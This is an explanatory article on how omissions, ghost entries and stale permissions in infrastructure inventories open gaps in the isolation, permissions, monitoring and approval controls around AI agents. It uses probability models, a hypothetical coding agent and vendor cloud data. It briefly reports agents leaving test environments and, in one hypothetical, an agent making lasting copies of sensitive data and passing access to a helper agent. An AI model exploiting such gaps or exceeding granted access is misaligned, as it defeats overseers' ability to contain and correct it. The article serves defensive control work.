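# Inaccurate infrastructure inventories and the control of AI agents

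## What an infrastructure inventory is and why AI control depends on it

An infrastructure inventory is an organisation's record of its machines, services, network paths, accounts and permissions, including the owner and purpose of each. Organisations kept such records long before AI, for accounting and repairs as much as for security. They now also need them to control AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can plan a task, operate other software and change real systems without a person directing each step. To limit an agent, an organisation closes off part of its network, restricts the agent's permissions, monitors its activity and requires a person to approve some actions first. The people who set these limits rely on the inventory to decide where to put them. If the inventory is wrong, the limits may be in the wrong place, and inspecting only the limits may not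 reveal the error.

### What the record holds

In *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies define an inventory as "an organized, regularly updated list" of an organisation's systems, hardware and software. OT means operational technology, the equipment that runs power stations, waterworks and factories. The agencies name fourteen details to collect first for every item. Some only identify the machine, such as its name, network address and model. Others bear directly on control: which services the machine runs, which user accounts exist on it, whether it keeps logs, and how much the organisation would suffer if it failed. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) sets a shorter list for organisations in general in the first of its security controls, including who owns each machine and whether anybody approved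 it to join the network.

An inventory entry can be simple. In a sample inventory that the UK Government publishes for a fictional ministry, one entry describes a remote login portal, classifies it as hardware, and lists the IT department and a senior official as its owners. Early versions of the sample leave two columns blank because the fictional team did not have the answers yet. Blanks do little harm because anyone can see them, but a column that somebody filled in years ago and nobody has looked at since is more dangerous.

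An account is an identity that a computer system recognises, and it can belong to a person or a program. A role is a named set of permissions, such as permission to read the sales database, that an administrator attaches to accounts instead of setting each permission separately. An access key is a long secret string that a program presents where a person would type a password. Any program that holds the key gets its permissions, so a copy left in an old script works as well as the original. Agents depend heavily on keys. They use secret keys or tokens to identify themselves to services and to one another, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with CISA and four other agencies.

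An outbound path is any route by which a machine can send traffic outside its own network, such as an internet connection. In *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also counts an industrial site's links to suppliers and to the organisation's own office network as external. This wider definition suits AI agents, because a machine with no internet connection may still be able to pass data to another machine that has one.

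### The forms it takes

Few organisations have just one inventory. The simplest kind is an asset list, often a spreadsheet with one row per machine. A configuration management database, or CMDB, also records how the entries relate, such as which program runs on which server and which team is responsible for it. In its general guidance, *Asset management* (2021), Britain's NCSC treats a CMDB as a possible centrepiece but warns that other tools may have to collect and process the data. A network diagram shows the paths between machines, which a plain list leaves out.

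A company that rents its machines from a cloud provider cannot fully rely on the provider's listing to establish what exists. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cloud has no central file of a customer's infrastructure. Each resource has its own interface, and an engineer has to know that a machine exists before checking its condition. Vendors sell scanners that sweep every region and type of resource to build a complete list, but the sweeps require constant queries and the results lag behind changes.

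Infrastructure as code is the newest form of inventory. Engineers describe the infrastructure they want in files, and a tool builds it. With Terraform, the dominant tool of this kind, the configuration files describe what should exist, and a separate state file lists what Terraform has built and the attributes it last found there. Both can differ from the actual state, which is what exists and is reachable or permitted at a given moment. The configuration files are attractive as an inventory because people and the tool read the same text, but they are complete only if nobody builds anything another way.

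### What each control draws on

An AI agent's control setup consists of isolation, permissions, monitoring and approvals. Each depends on a different part of the inventory.

Isolating an agent means running it in a closed-off part of the network, with a firewall (a device or program that passes or blocks traffic by rule) at the edge. To write the rules, an engineer has to know which machines are inside, what each one needs to connect to, and what other routes lead out. The NCSC asks industrial operators to keep a central record of the protocols and ports that each machine needs, and to configure their firewalls from it for traffic in both directions. But a firewall filters only the traffic that passes through it, and a route missing from the record may bypass the firewall. The NCSC gives the example of suppliers' equipment that arrives with a built-in mobile-phone modem.

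The part of the inventory relevant to permissions is the list of accounts, roles and keys. The usual principle is least privilege, which means an agent should have only the access its task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want a trusted registry that links each agent to its authorised roles, with no access for any agent or key missing from it. This deny-by-default rule blocks everything not expressly allowed, so omissions are fairly harmless. Entries that should have been removed can do more harm. The agencies warn that outdated lists of allowed actions can give agents access beyond what anyone intended. Their example is a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the company reviewed only on the day of deployment. A stale permission is access that still works after the need for it has ended.

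Monitoring covers only the machines someone has enrolled, either by installing a program that reports on them or by sending their logs to a central store. The NCSC therefore presents asset management as a way to find out which data sources a monitoring team should have. Omissions are the harmful errors here, because an unenrolled machine sends no alerts and so looks the same on a dashboard as a machine that is behaving well. Agents widen this gap because they act through other software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that an agent's tools may operate outside the monitored area, so even a complete log of the agent can omit some of what it did.

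Approval requires a person to read a request and answer it, but somebody must first decide which actions need a request. The six agencies want system designers or operators to make that decision, never the agent. They suggest sorting actions by likely impact and by how easily they can be reversed. Their examples of actions that need human approval include sending network traffic to the outside and deleting critical records. This sorting relies on the inventory's notes on each system's purpose and importance. If the inventory lists a server as a test machine while paying customers depend on it, a deletion there goes through without approval. The inventory's owner field also determines who receives a request and whether that person understands it.

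Agents themselves belong in the inventory. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), which draws on a survey the industry body ran with the security vendor Token Security, argues this by describing what happens to an unlisted agent. The security team cannot set approval rules for it. It may inherit permissions from an existing tool or account that nobody reviewed with an agent in mind. After an incident, investigators do not know whom to call. No one is likely to retire the agent, because no one formally took responsibility for it. Token Security sells agent-discovery tools and so has an interest in this argument, but the argument holds without the survey figures, because approval, permission review, incident response and retirement all require knowing that the agent exists.

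### Three ways for an entry to be wrong

The security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires an inventory that "accurately reflects the system" and includes every component in it. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for the US government, reproduces this requirement in its *Configuration Management*. An inventory can fail to meet it in three ways. It can leave out something that exists (an omission), list something that no longer exists (a ghost entry), or describe a real thing wrongly (an attribute error), such as listing a machine as offline when it has internet access.

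The scoring method that CIS publishes identifies omissions more clearly than ghosts. An assessor compares the recorded machines with those that people or scans have detected. Suppose a company has 50 entries, a scan detects 48 machines, and 45 machines appear in both. The three detected machines without an entry are omissions. The five entries without a detected machine may be ghosts, or they may be disconnected laptops or paused cloud machines, which CIS describes as hard to track. The accuracy score is the share of detected machines that have an entry, here 45 out of 48, or 94%.

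Twenty more ghost entries would leave that score at 94%, because the calculation excludes them. A second score measures how many entries contain all the necessary details, whether or not those details are correct. So the machine listed as offline passes both tests. A machine that the scan could not reach and nobody wrote down doesn't lower either score, because it appears in neither the scan nor the list. The method is a reasonable check on whether a company maintains its list, but a much weaker check on whether one can safely use that list to set limits on an AI agent.

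### How the errors arise

Most inventories start out roughly accurate and get worse. Drift is the growing difference between the recorded or intended state and the actual state, and much of it comes from engineers making reasonable changes as part of their jobs. Yang and colleagues interviewed a major cloud provider about why engineers make changes by hand even where code files are supposed to govern everything. During an outage, engineers want to apply a fix immediately. When tuning performance, clicking a button in a dashboard is quicker than writing and deploying code for every trial. Debugging requires extra logging or a temporary dashboard, which the files support poorly. The researchers treat all of these as valid changes, but the record becomes inaccurate when nobody copies them back into the files.

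Terraform detects when an engineer manually alters a machine it built, but it has no record of a machine that an engineer creates by hand. In the paper's example, two extra machines appear beside the ones in the files, and finding them means searching through audit logs, tickets and several cloud services. When Terraform does detect a change, it treats the files as correct and by default will change the infrastructure back to match them, so a routine update could reopen an outbound path that an engineer had closed by hand.

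Departing staff take knowledge with them. The NCSC remarks that where an industrial operator never had a formal process for changes, its experts probably still know what changed. When one of them resigns, the inventory entries naming that person as owner become wrong, and any program that only that person knew about becomes an undocumented service, a running program or interface that no current record or owner accounts for. Old tests also leave undocumented services behind. CIS specifically lists demonstration systems and temporary test systems among the systems to identify or isolate. A test machine has no shutdown date unless somebody sets one, and by the time it should be shut down, its builder is usually busy with other work.

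Suppliers add equipment and connections that the customer did not design. For example, a built-in modem may give the supplier unrestricted remote access to the device, and possibly to the network around it, while the customer's diagram shows no outside connection. The diagram is wrong because the customer didn't know about the modem. In a case like this, the customer could find out only by asking the supplier or inspecting the hardware.

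Entries can also become wrong without anyone in the organisation changing anything. A supplier may move its service to a new address, or a stranger may register a domain name that has lapsed. The NCSC includes domain names, address ranges and digital certificates in what an inventory should cover, and all of these depend partly on outsiders. A ghost entry of this sort can be a security risk. If a firewall still allows traffic to an address that a supplier gave up, it will allow traffic to whoever holds the address next. For this reason the NCSC recommends giving each record a "last seen" date or a confidence score, which helps readers judge how far to trust it, and collecting data perhaps weekly for servers and daily for desktop computers.

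### A small company and its coding agent

An imaginary company of thirty people sells booking software and uses an AI agent to write and test code. According to the company's inventory, the agent can reach only the repository, where the company stores its source code, and a test server. An engineer must approve every release to the live website. These controls would be tight if the inventory were accurate, but it differs from the actual setup in three places.

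| Part of the inventory | Recorded | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Network paths | The test server has no outbound path | The test server can reach the internet |
| The agent's account | Access to the repository and the test server | Also read access to the customer database |
| Programs on the test server | A test copy of the booking software | Also a small program that publishes new versions to the live website |

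An engineer opened the outbound path during an outage in March so that the test server could fetch a repair from a supplier. The engineer fixed the fault at two in the morning and left the path open. The server's inventory entry still describes it as offline, an attribute error that defeats the isolation control. The company let the agent handle confidential code because it believed nothing could leave the server. Rereading the inventory would not reveal the error, but checking the network logs would quickly reveal it, because a machine listed as offline should not be exchanging traffic with outside addresses.

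The database access is a stale permission. The agent needed it for two weeks while the company moved its customer records to a new format. When the project closed, someone corrected the inventory but forgot to remove the access from the agent's role. This violates least privilege, and isolation does not make up for it, because the database is on the same internal network as the test server and the company relied on permissions to keep the agent out. The agent could cause harm without malice. If it is asked to find out why a booking total is wrong, it may well consult the customer records, because the access works and the answer is probably there. Comparing the role's real permissions with the inventory would expose the mismatch.

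The third discrepancy is an undocumented service. A developer who left last year wrote a program that takes finished versions of the software from a folder on the test server and puts them on the live website. The program lacks the approval step and log of the official release process, so work that the agent leaves in the folder can go live without anyone approving it. The program isn't monitored either, because nobody knew it existed. The company would most likely discover it by noticing a change on the website that no one had approved.

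### Risky settings and software flaws

An agent can also end up somewhere it should not be when the inventory is accurate. One possible cause is a known but risky setting. Suppose the company's record had correctly stated that the test server could reach the internet, and a manager had accepted the danger to save time. The manager may have judged badly, but anyone reading the inventory could see the problem and argue about it. Another possible cause is an unknown software flaw. Suppose the record and the firewall rules were both right, but a bug in the firewall's own code let traffic through. Comparing the record with the network's intended layout would not reveal the bug, and the manufacturer would have to fix it.

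Official classifications do not make quite this distinction. *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)* sorts vulnerabilities into software flaws, security configuration issues and the misuse of legitimate features, and NIST has a separate scale for rating the severity of configuration issues. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, gives the example of a configuration issue in which a program has access to data it should not see. The booking company's agent fits that description, and would still fit it if the company had recorded and approved the database access. These categories are based on where the weakness lies, while inventory error depends on whether the people in charge had a true description of it. The word "misconfiguration" in an incident report therefore does not show which of the two problems the organisation had.

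Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* contrasts an OpenAI agent that left its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw with the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, where the company had told its model that it had no internet access when it did. Patching the flaw would address the first problem, but the second required someone to check what the model had been told against the actual network.

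The categories can also combine. When news of a serious flaw breaks, the NCSC expects an organisation to be able to say quickly whether it is affected. A company with an unlisted server may answer no in good faith and leave the server unpatched, so the omission from the inventory keeps the manufacturer's programming error exploitable after a fix is available.

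## Theory: how an error in the record becomes a gap in control

Let A be the set of things that exist in an organisation's systems at a given moment, and let R be the set of things its inventory lists. These can be machines, accounts, permissions or network paths, as long as both sets contain the same kind of thing. Omissions are things in A that are missing from R, ghost entries are things in R that are missing from A, and attribute errors affect things that are in both sets.

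### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the share of A that is in R. Accuracy is the share of R that is in A and correctly described. Suppose a company runs 500 machines and its inventory has 480 entries, of which 30 are ghosts and 20 describe real machines incorrectly. The inventory includes 450 of the 500 machines, so its coverage is 90%. Of its 480 entries, 430 are correct, so its accuracy is also about 90%.

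Accuracy is easier to measure than coverage. Someone can pick fifty inventory entries at random, look for each machine and count the mistakes. Nobody can measure coverage that way, because picking a random sample of the machines that exist requires a complete list of them, and a company with such a list would already have full coverage. The score that CIS calls accuracy is an estimate of coverage that uses the machines a scan detected as a substitute for the machines that exist.

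Both measures depend on what one counts. The imaginary booking company listed its test server as offline, although the server could reach the internet. That is an attribute error in a list of machines but an omission in a list of network paths, because the open connection has no entry. A company with perfect coverage of its machines can therefore still have poor coverage of its paths, which are what matter for isolating an agent.

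### Which errors open gaps

To contain an agent, a company needs adequate controls on every member of A that the agent could reach or use. But its engineers work from R, and for each entry they write a firewall rule, set a permission or switch on monitoring. An omitted machine gets none of these controls because nobody knew it was there. A machine with an attribute error gets controls that suit a different machine, as the booking company's test server did. For a ghost entry, the engineers write rules that protect nothing, which wastes their time but usually leaves no gap.

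A ghost entry can do harm when something that refers to the missing system still works. Say a company scraps its backup server but keeps the server's account, which can read every database. Any program that holds the account's key can still read those databases. The ghost entry also makes the stale permission harder to spot, because a reviewer who sees the backup server in the inventory will think the account is still needed.

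Lapsed domain names cause similar trouble, because an agent could install software from a name's new owner. To find the ghost entries that are dangerous in this way, someone has to check that the system each permission was meant for still exists and still belongs to the same people. A count of all ghost entries would not show how many of them carry this risk.

### Low error rates in large networks

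Suppose that each of a company's 500 machines independently has a 0.2% chance of an outbound path that the inventory omits. The chance that none of them has such a path is 0.998^500, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. An auditor who checked a sample of these machines would probably find no errors.

This calculation assumes that the machines have the same chance of an error and that the errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. If engineers built the 500 machines from ten templates, and a mistake in a template carried over to its 50 copies, the chance of any unrecorded path would be only about 2%. But one bad template would open 50 paths, so the expected number of open machines would still be one. An agent on a randomly chosen machine would face the same 0.2% risk either way.

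The company could lower the 63% in two ways. It could improve its records, but getting below 5% across all 500 machines would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per machine, a twentieth of the original rate. Or it could confine the agent to an isolated group of 20 machines, where the chance of at least one unrecorded path is about 4% even at the original rate. Isolating the agent is probably much easier, provided that the group really is isolated.

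### How unrecorded changes pile up

Unrecorded changes build up between scans. Suppose engineers make 20 changes a day without recording them, a weekly scan has a 90% chance of finding each outstanding change, and someone corrects the inventory as soon as the scan finishes. Each week adds 140 changes to those the previous scan missed. After a few weeks, the total settles at about 156 unrecorded changes just before each scan and 16 just after it. The average is 20 × 7 × (1/0.9 − 1/2), or about 86. The first term in the brackets gives the peak before the scan, and the second subtracts half a week's changes because they arrive evenly through the week.

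With these figures, scanning more often helps more than scanning more thoroughly. A perfect weekly scan would leave an average of 70 unrecorded changes, while a daily scan with the same 90% detection rate would leave about 12. Each day that staff take to update the inventory after a scan also adds 20 changes to the average.

The most doubtful assumption is that each weekly scan has an independent 90% chance of finding a change that earlier scans missed. If the scanner instead catches 90% of changes and can never detect the other 10%, the backlog grows without limit. Two undetectable changes a day add up to 730 in a year, however often the scan runs.

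Evidence from the public internet suggests that many misses are of this lasting kind. *Beyond Counting* (Richter, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2016) compared eight internet-wide scans with a month of server logs from a large content delivery network, a company that delivers websites from servers near their visitors. Of 950 million addresses, more than 40% were active in the logs but did not respond to the scans. The researchers attributed most of this to firewalls that block replies, equipment that shares one address among several machines, and machines that respond only intermittently. A firewall that blocks replies this week will probably block them next week. A company scanning its own network from the inside should miss fewer machines, and a month of logs naturally catches more than eight snapshots, but 90% per scan may still be optimistic.

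An inventory can be wrong even when its total matches the number of machines. The same study found that the number of active addresses had barely grown since 2014, yet more than a quarter of the addresses in use changed during 2015. Likewise, a company with 500 machines and 500 inventory entries may have lost and gained dozens of machines since anyone last checked.

### Why repetition matters for agents

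An unrecorded path or stale permission does no harm until something uses it. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using one on any given run. Over 30,000 runs, the chance that this happens at least once is about 95%. A person doing the same task five times each working day would need more than twenty years to do it 30,000 times, but a company that runs its agent 1,000 times a day reaches that total in a month.

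Testing before release is unlikely to reveal the problem. A hundred trial runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing it, and a thousand less than 10%. The time it takes to correct the inventory therefore matters more for an agent than for a person. At 1,000 runs a day, a gap that stays open for four days has about a 33% chance of being used.

These figures assume that runs are independent and equally risky, which is only roughly true of agents. If the agent looks for another route only when a download fails, the risk is concentrated in those runs, and a thousand successful downloads provide very little evidence about it. A supplier's outage could then cause hundreds of runs to look for another route on the same afternoon. The average over a year might still be 1 in 10,000, but the company would have much less time to notice and respond.

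### Safeguards that rely on the same record

Companies often respond to imperfect safeguards by adding more of them, an approach called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of a safety technique that fails 1 time in 100. Stacking several such techniques can cut the chance of total failure to 1 in 10 billion, but only if they fail independently.

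Suppose a company has a firewall, a monitoring system and an approval step, and each misses 5% of the cases it should catch. If the misses are independent, all three fail together in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%, of cases. Suppose instead that all three rely on the same inventory and that 2% of cases involve something missing from it. The firewall has no rule for those cases, the monitoring system collects no logs, and nobody receives an approval request, so all three fail in that 2%, plus a tiny share of the remaining 98%.

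| Setup | Cases in which all three fail |
|---|---|
| Independent safeguards, each missing 5% | 0.0125% |
| Same safeguards, with 2% of cases missing from their shared inventory | 2.01% |
| Shared inventory as before, but each safeguard otherwise misses only 1% | 2.00% |
| Shared inventory as before, but one of the three safeguards does not use it | 0.11% |

Joint failure becomes about 160 times as common, and better safeguards hardly help. Having one safeguard that gets its information from a source other than the inventory helps far more. For example, the company could monitor all traffic at its internet provider's end of the line, where an unlisted machine is as visible as a listed one. This would miss traffic on a separate connection through another provider, so the 0.11% holds only if the safeguard is independent of whatever caused the omission.

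Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the shared weakness. If three safeguards each missed 5% in total, with 2 of those 5 percentage points caused by inventory errors, their separate results would look the same as those of three independent safeguards. Joint testing would help only if the test cases included unlisted systems, and they won't if the testers choose their targets from the inventory.

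Independent failure is hard to achieve even when it is the explicit aim. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative models to build, defend and test software, cites an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents write 48 versions of one program. Although the agents used 23 models and three programming languages, the versions' failures still overlapped substantially. Common training is one plausible reason. A shared inventory is a more direct cause of shared failures, because an error in it can make safeguards from unrelated manufacturers fail on the same machine.

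### Estimating what two lists both miss

People can sometimes estimate how many things they have failed to find, even though they can't list them. Ecologists do this with animals, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same method can be applied to an inventory and a scan.

Suppose the inventory lists 900 machines and a scan finds 800, of which 720 are in the inventory. The scan found 80% of the listed machines (720 of 900). If it also found 80% of all machines, the total is 800 ÷ 0.8, or 1,000. The inventory and the scan together contain 980 machines (900 + 800 − 720), so about 20 are in neither. The inventory's estimated coverage is 90% (900 of 1,000). Its CIS accuracy score is also 90%, because 720 of the 800 detected machines are in the inventory. The score is a fair estimate of coverage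 if the capture-recapture assumptions hold.

*Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2017) sets out four assumptions for estimating the size of a population from two overlapping lists. Each item must have one consistent identity across the lists, the lists must cover the same population, every item must have the same chance of detection, and appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other. A company's machines are likely to violate the last two. An ordinary office server has an owner who registered it and software that answers scans, while a forgotten test machine behind its own firewall has neither. The inventory and the scan therefore find and miss many of the same machines. The large overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate of the total number of machines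 is too low.

The error can be large. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, 800 ordinary and 200 obscure, and the inventory and the scan each find 90% of the ordinary machines and 20% of the obscure ones. Each list would then have 760 machines, with 656 on both. The formula would give a total of about 880, which implies that 16 machines are on neither list, when the true number is 136. The error would be greatest for the obscure machines, which the company most needs to know about.

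Ghost entries instead raise the estimate. If 60 of the 900 inventory entries in the earlier example were ghosts, removing them would reduce the estimated total from 1,000 to about 933. A company should therefore remove ghost entries before using the formula. The method cannot account for some machines at all. Zander and colleagues give the example of a printer behind a firewall that sends no traffic outside and answers no queries. No combination of their sources could detect it, so it is not part of the population they estimate.

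More lists can correct for some of the overlap. Zander and colleagues combined nine sources, including scans, game-server logs and lists of spam senders, using statistical models that account for sources tending to find the same addresses. They observed 842 million internet addresses in use and estimated a true total of about 1.2 billion at the end of 2014. On seven networks where they could check the real numbers, the estimates were up to ten times closer to the truth than the simple counts. Richter and colleagues later observed 1.2 billion addresses in their logs for 2015, which broadly supports the estimate. For a company, a third list might come from the cloud provider's bills or from login records. With only an inventory and a scan, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

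### When approved changes combine

All the gaps so far come from errors in the inventory, but a gap can also appear when coverage and accuracy are both 100% and somebody approved every change. Suppose one manager lets an agent read customer records so that it can answer questions about bookings. Another manager lets it send email outside the company so that it can issue receipts. Both decisions are reasonable, but together they let the agent email customer records to strangers, which neither manager approved.

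Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. In *On Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman represented permissions as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and the permitted actions in the cells. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else permission to read it. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible system, whether some sequence of allowed commands could give a particular user a particular right.

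The question may still have an answer for any given system. Harrison and colleagues found a method that works whenever each command makes only one change, although they admitted that such systems are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in a proof about that case.

A proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It describes two harmless capabilities and a forbidden third one that becomes available only when both are present. An agent with just one of the harmless capabilities passes a safety check, but two agents with one each can reach the forbidden capability by working together. Spera acknowledges that security specialists have known about such combinations for decades. The paper also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent tasks included a step that needed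 several tools at once. This suggests that the conditions for such combinations are common, but it does not measure how often the result is unsafe.

Spera shows that a computer can quickly work out everything an agent could reach, given a list of the agent's capabilities and the rules for combining them. But that list is also an inventory, so it can have omissions too. If nobody has recorded that an agent with both database access and outgoing email can leak data, the calculation will not flag that combination.

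*Agentic Shadow Infrastructure* (Campbell, 2026) describes how combinations of permissions could build up over time. In its main example, a company approves an agent to analyse one dataset, then approves three changes that let it create temporary storage for that dataset, read a second, more sensitive dataset, and delegate work to a helper agent. The agent then puts the sensitive data into storage that never expires and gives the helper lasting access to it. Campbell argues that the danger arises as soon as the company approves the third change, before the agent has created anything that a comparison with the approved setup could detect.

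Campbell's case is not the best illustration of the general argument. The company approved storage only for the first dataset and only for a limited time. If the system had enforced both conditions, the agent could not have made a lasting copy of the second dataset. The agent's real permission must therefore have been broader than the one on record, which makes this at least partly an ordinary attribute error. The general argument still holds, because in the customer-records example the agent can misuse the two permissions together even if the system enforces each exactly as approved.

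Campbell also gives a counterexample in which a company approves a second summarising tool, a looser limit on how often the agent may send reports, and a new report format. The list of approved changes grows just as long, but the agent gains no worrying new access. Both cases are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment.

The available evidence from a real network predates AI agents. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) analysed an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They mapped who had logged in where, who belonged to which group, and who could administer which machines. Following these links showed that an intruder in control of almost any machine could then take over many others. They attributed this to an accumulation of "locally reasonable decisions" to grant extra privileges, which nobody had the tools to view as a whole.

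This is good evidence that permissions can add up to far more access than anyone intended, at least in one organisation. It is less clear how much of the access came from combinations of valid permissions. Dunagan and colleagues also describe administrators who kept their privileges on old servers after changing jobs, and large groups that kept access to a machine set up for a single presentation. An accurate inventory would have helped to expose these stale permissions.

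Managers could look for dangerous combinations by reviewing an agent's permissions together instead of one at a time. In the customer-records example, this would probably work because the second manager would see the database access and ask about it. But the review requires an accurate inventory of what the agent can already do, including what it can do through other agents. Without that inventory, a reviewer has little chance of noticing dangerous combinations, although the inventory will not prevent them by itself.

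### Are most omissions harmless?

A large backlog of unrecorded changes can be dangerous even though most of them are probably harmless. A forgotten test machine with no valuable data or useful connections, for example, poses little threat, and a company that tried to record every trivial change would waste a great deal of effort. But if only 1% of unrecorded changes open a real gap, the earlier average of 86 still gives about a 58% chance that at least one gap is open at any given time.

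It is also hard to tell in advance which omissions are harmless. In the *Heat-ray* study, software proposed a limited set of changes to permissions and logins. By the researchers' calculations, these would reduce by 96% the number of machines from which an intruder could reach a large part of the organisation. Much of the risk therefore came from a small share of the links. But the software found those links by analysing the whole network, and it did much better than simple rules that judged each link on its own features. A company with an incomplete map might not be able to identify them.

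People tend to leave out of an inventory the machines that they built in a hurry, inherited from a departed colleague or meant to delete. These machines are also less likely to have an owner, recent updates or monitoring. An unlisted machine is therefore probably more dangerous on average than a listed one, although these calculations cannot establish that.

### Does deny by default make the inventory unnecessary?

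A stronger objection is that most omissions from the inventory fail safely when access is denied by default, because usually something stops working and its owner complains.

A deny-by-default rule works only on routes that have a filter, and a supplier's built-in modem may have none. To filter every route, engineers need to know all the routes, so they still depend on the inventory. If a network has 40 exits and filters on only 39, traffic can still leave through the unfiltered one, even though the written policy is to deny by default.

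The list of exceptions can also be wrong without being outdated. If the agent is allowed to contact an internal server that the inventory wrongly lists as having no internet access, it may be able to reach the internet through that server, even though the firewall enforces its rules correctly.

The objection is most convincing when the design leaves very little to record. Suppose an agent runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with a single network connection, and all traffic on that connection passes through one filter. The company then needs to know that there is no second connection, that the filter works and that every destination on the allowed list is still what the company thinks it is, but it doesn't need a perfect list of everything else it owns. These facts are much easier to check than a full inventory, though someone still has to check them against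 the actual network.

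## Cloud measurements and surveys: how common stale access and unknown systems are

Measuring how often inventories are wrong requires both a company's inventory and an independent check of what exists. Few companies show outsiders either, though government auditors sometimes get to see both. The largest published datasets come from firms that sell monitoring and security tools and count settings in their customers' cloud accounts. These datasets cover thousands of organisations, but they record only what is in the accounts. A scan can find a key that nobody has used for a year, but it doesn't show whether the customer's inventory lists that key as active, as retired or not at all.

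The scanners also cover only the cloud accounts that customers connect to them, so the figures leave out forgotten accounts, which are some of the worst inventory omissions. The customers may not be typical either. A company that buys security software may be more careful than average, or it may have bought the software because it was in trouble. The sellers benefit from bad news, which probably affects which numbers they publish and how they phrase them more than the counts themselves.

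### Old keys

The November 2026 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* analysed thousands of organisations that use the monitoring company's products, mostly with data from September 2026. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the share of user accounts with an access key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. On Google Cloud, the share of service accounts (accounts that belong to programs) with keys that old rose from about 17% to 29%. On Microsoft's cloud, the share of registered applications with keys that old peaked at about 17% in 2024 and has since fallen to about 13%.

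Datadog counted only accounts with at least one working key, so the share can rise without anyone keeping more old keys. Suppose a company has 100 accounts with keys, 20 of which have keys more than three years old. If it moves 33 of the other accounts to temporary credentials, the share rises from 20% to 30%, because 67 accounts with keys remain. Some customers have made this kind of change. Among those that use GitHub's automation service to deploy software to AWS, 54% now do so entirely without stored keys, up from 37% in 2024. But 43% of AWS users have a key created in the past year, so companies are still issuing keys, and at least part of the rise is probably due to keys getting older.

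A key's age is only a rough guide to whether it is stale. A monthly payroll job may still use a four-year-old key that the inventory lists correctly, and a key made last month is already stale if the project it was made for has finished. Datadog describes long-lived keys as "pervasive, old, and unused" but gives no figure for how many are unused.

Microsoft's Azure Foundry, which companies use to run language models, creates long-lived keys with each new resource by default, and 97% of the Azure organisations in the data keep this default. An inventory that lists only keys that employees requested would omit these.

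### Unused accounts with too much access

The security company Tenable measured use directly, in cloud systems that its software scanned between April and October 2025. Tenable (2026) found that 49% of identities with critically excessive permissions were dormant, meaning unused for at least 90 days. An identity can be a person's account, a program's account or a role. This figure is more useful than most vendor figures because it is a rate per identity. Some of these identities should be idle, such as an administrator account that a company keeps for emergencies, so the share that is really stale must be lower than 49%.

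Stale access seems to contribute to breaches, according to companies that had them. In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity Security* (2025), 31% of organisations that had suffered a cloud breach blamed excessive permissions, and 27% blamed weak identity hygiene. Weak identity hygiene includes unused credentials and abandoned accounts, but also logins without a second factor, which are unrelated to inventory errors.

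AI services have their own leftover roles. In Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), 18% of organisations had at least one role that Amazon's AI services could take on and that had excessive permissions, and in 13% the excess was critical. Tenable also found that 73% of the roles for SageMaker, Amazon's service for building models, were inactive, as were 70% of the roles for agents on Bedrock, its service for running them. Tenable (2026) describes these as default roles, so many are probably left over from trials. Such a role can easily be missing from an inventory, because the person who tried the service may never have known the role existed.

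Another of Tenable's figures, 52%, is hard to use because the company has published two versions of it. On its blog, Tenable reports that 52% of non-human identities have critical excessive permissions. A Tenable marketing manager told Information Security Buzz that 52% of organisations have such identities. For a company with 1,000 non-human identities, the first version implies that about 520 have these permissions, while the second may imply that just one does. The full report appears to support the second version.

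*The State of Cloud and AI Security in 2026* (Nuth, 2026) reports that, in Tenable's data, the share of organisations with unused or unreplaced keys on high-risk identities fell from 84% in 2024 to 65%. Datadog's numbers rose, but Datadog counted accounts with old keys, whatever those accounts could do, while Tenable counted organisations with at least one unused or unreplaced key on a high-risk identity. Companies could have removed or replaced their most dangerous keys while the rest grew older.

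### Open network rules and the time to fix them

Intruder, which sells security scanning, checked the cloud settings of 3,000 organisations over the 12 months to July 2026. *2026 Cloud Security Index* (Andrew, 2026) gives most of the results per cloud account. A cloud account holds a customer's rented machines and data. It can contain thousands of machines, and one organisation can have many accounts. On Google Cloud, 75% of cloud accounts contained an unused service account, and 29% contained an unused service account key.

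Permissive firewall rules affected 83% of AWS accounts, 45% of Azure accounts and 34% of Google Cloud accounts. The AWS figure is probably due in large part to Amazon's default network access list, which lets all traffic through and which many companies leave unchanged because a second filter controls what reaches each machine. Andrew accepts that these rules "may not expose anything dangerous today" but argues for tightening them because later development work could make them dangerous.

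All of these rules may be in the customers' inventories, so they do not prove that any inventory was wrong. The most common rule also concerns incoming traffic, whereas isolating an AI agent depends largely on restricting outgoing traffic. None of the three vendors published a count of outbound paths unknown to the customer, the figure an engineer setting up an isolated network would most want.

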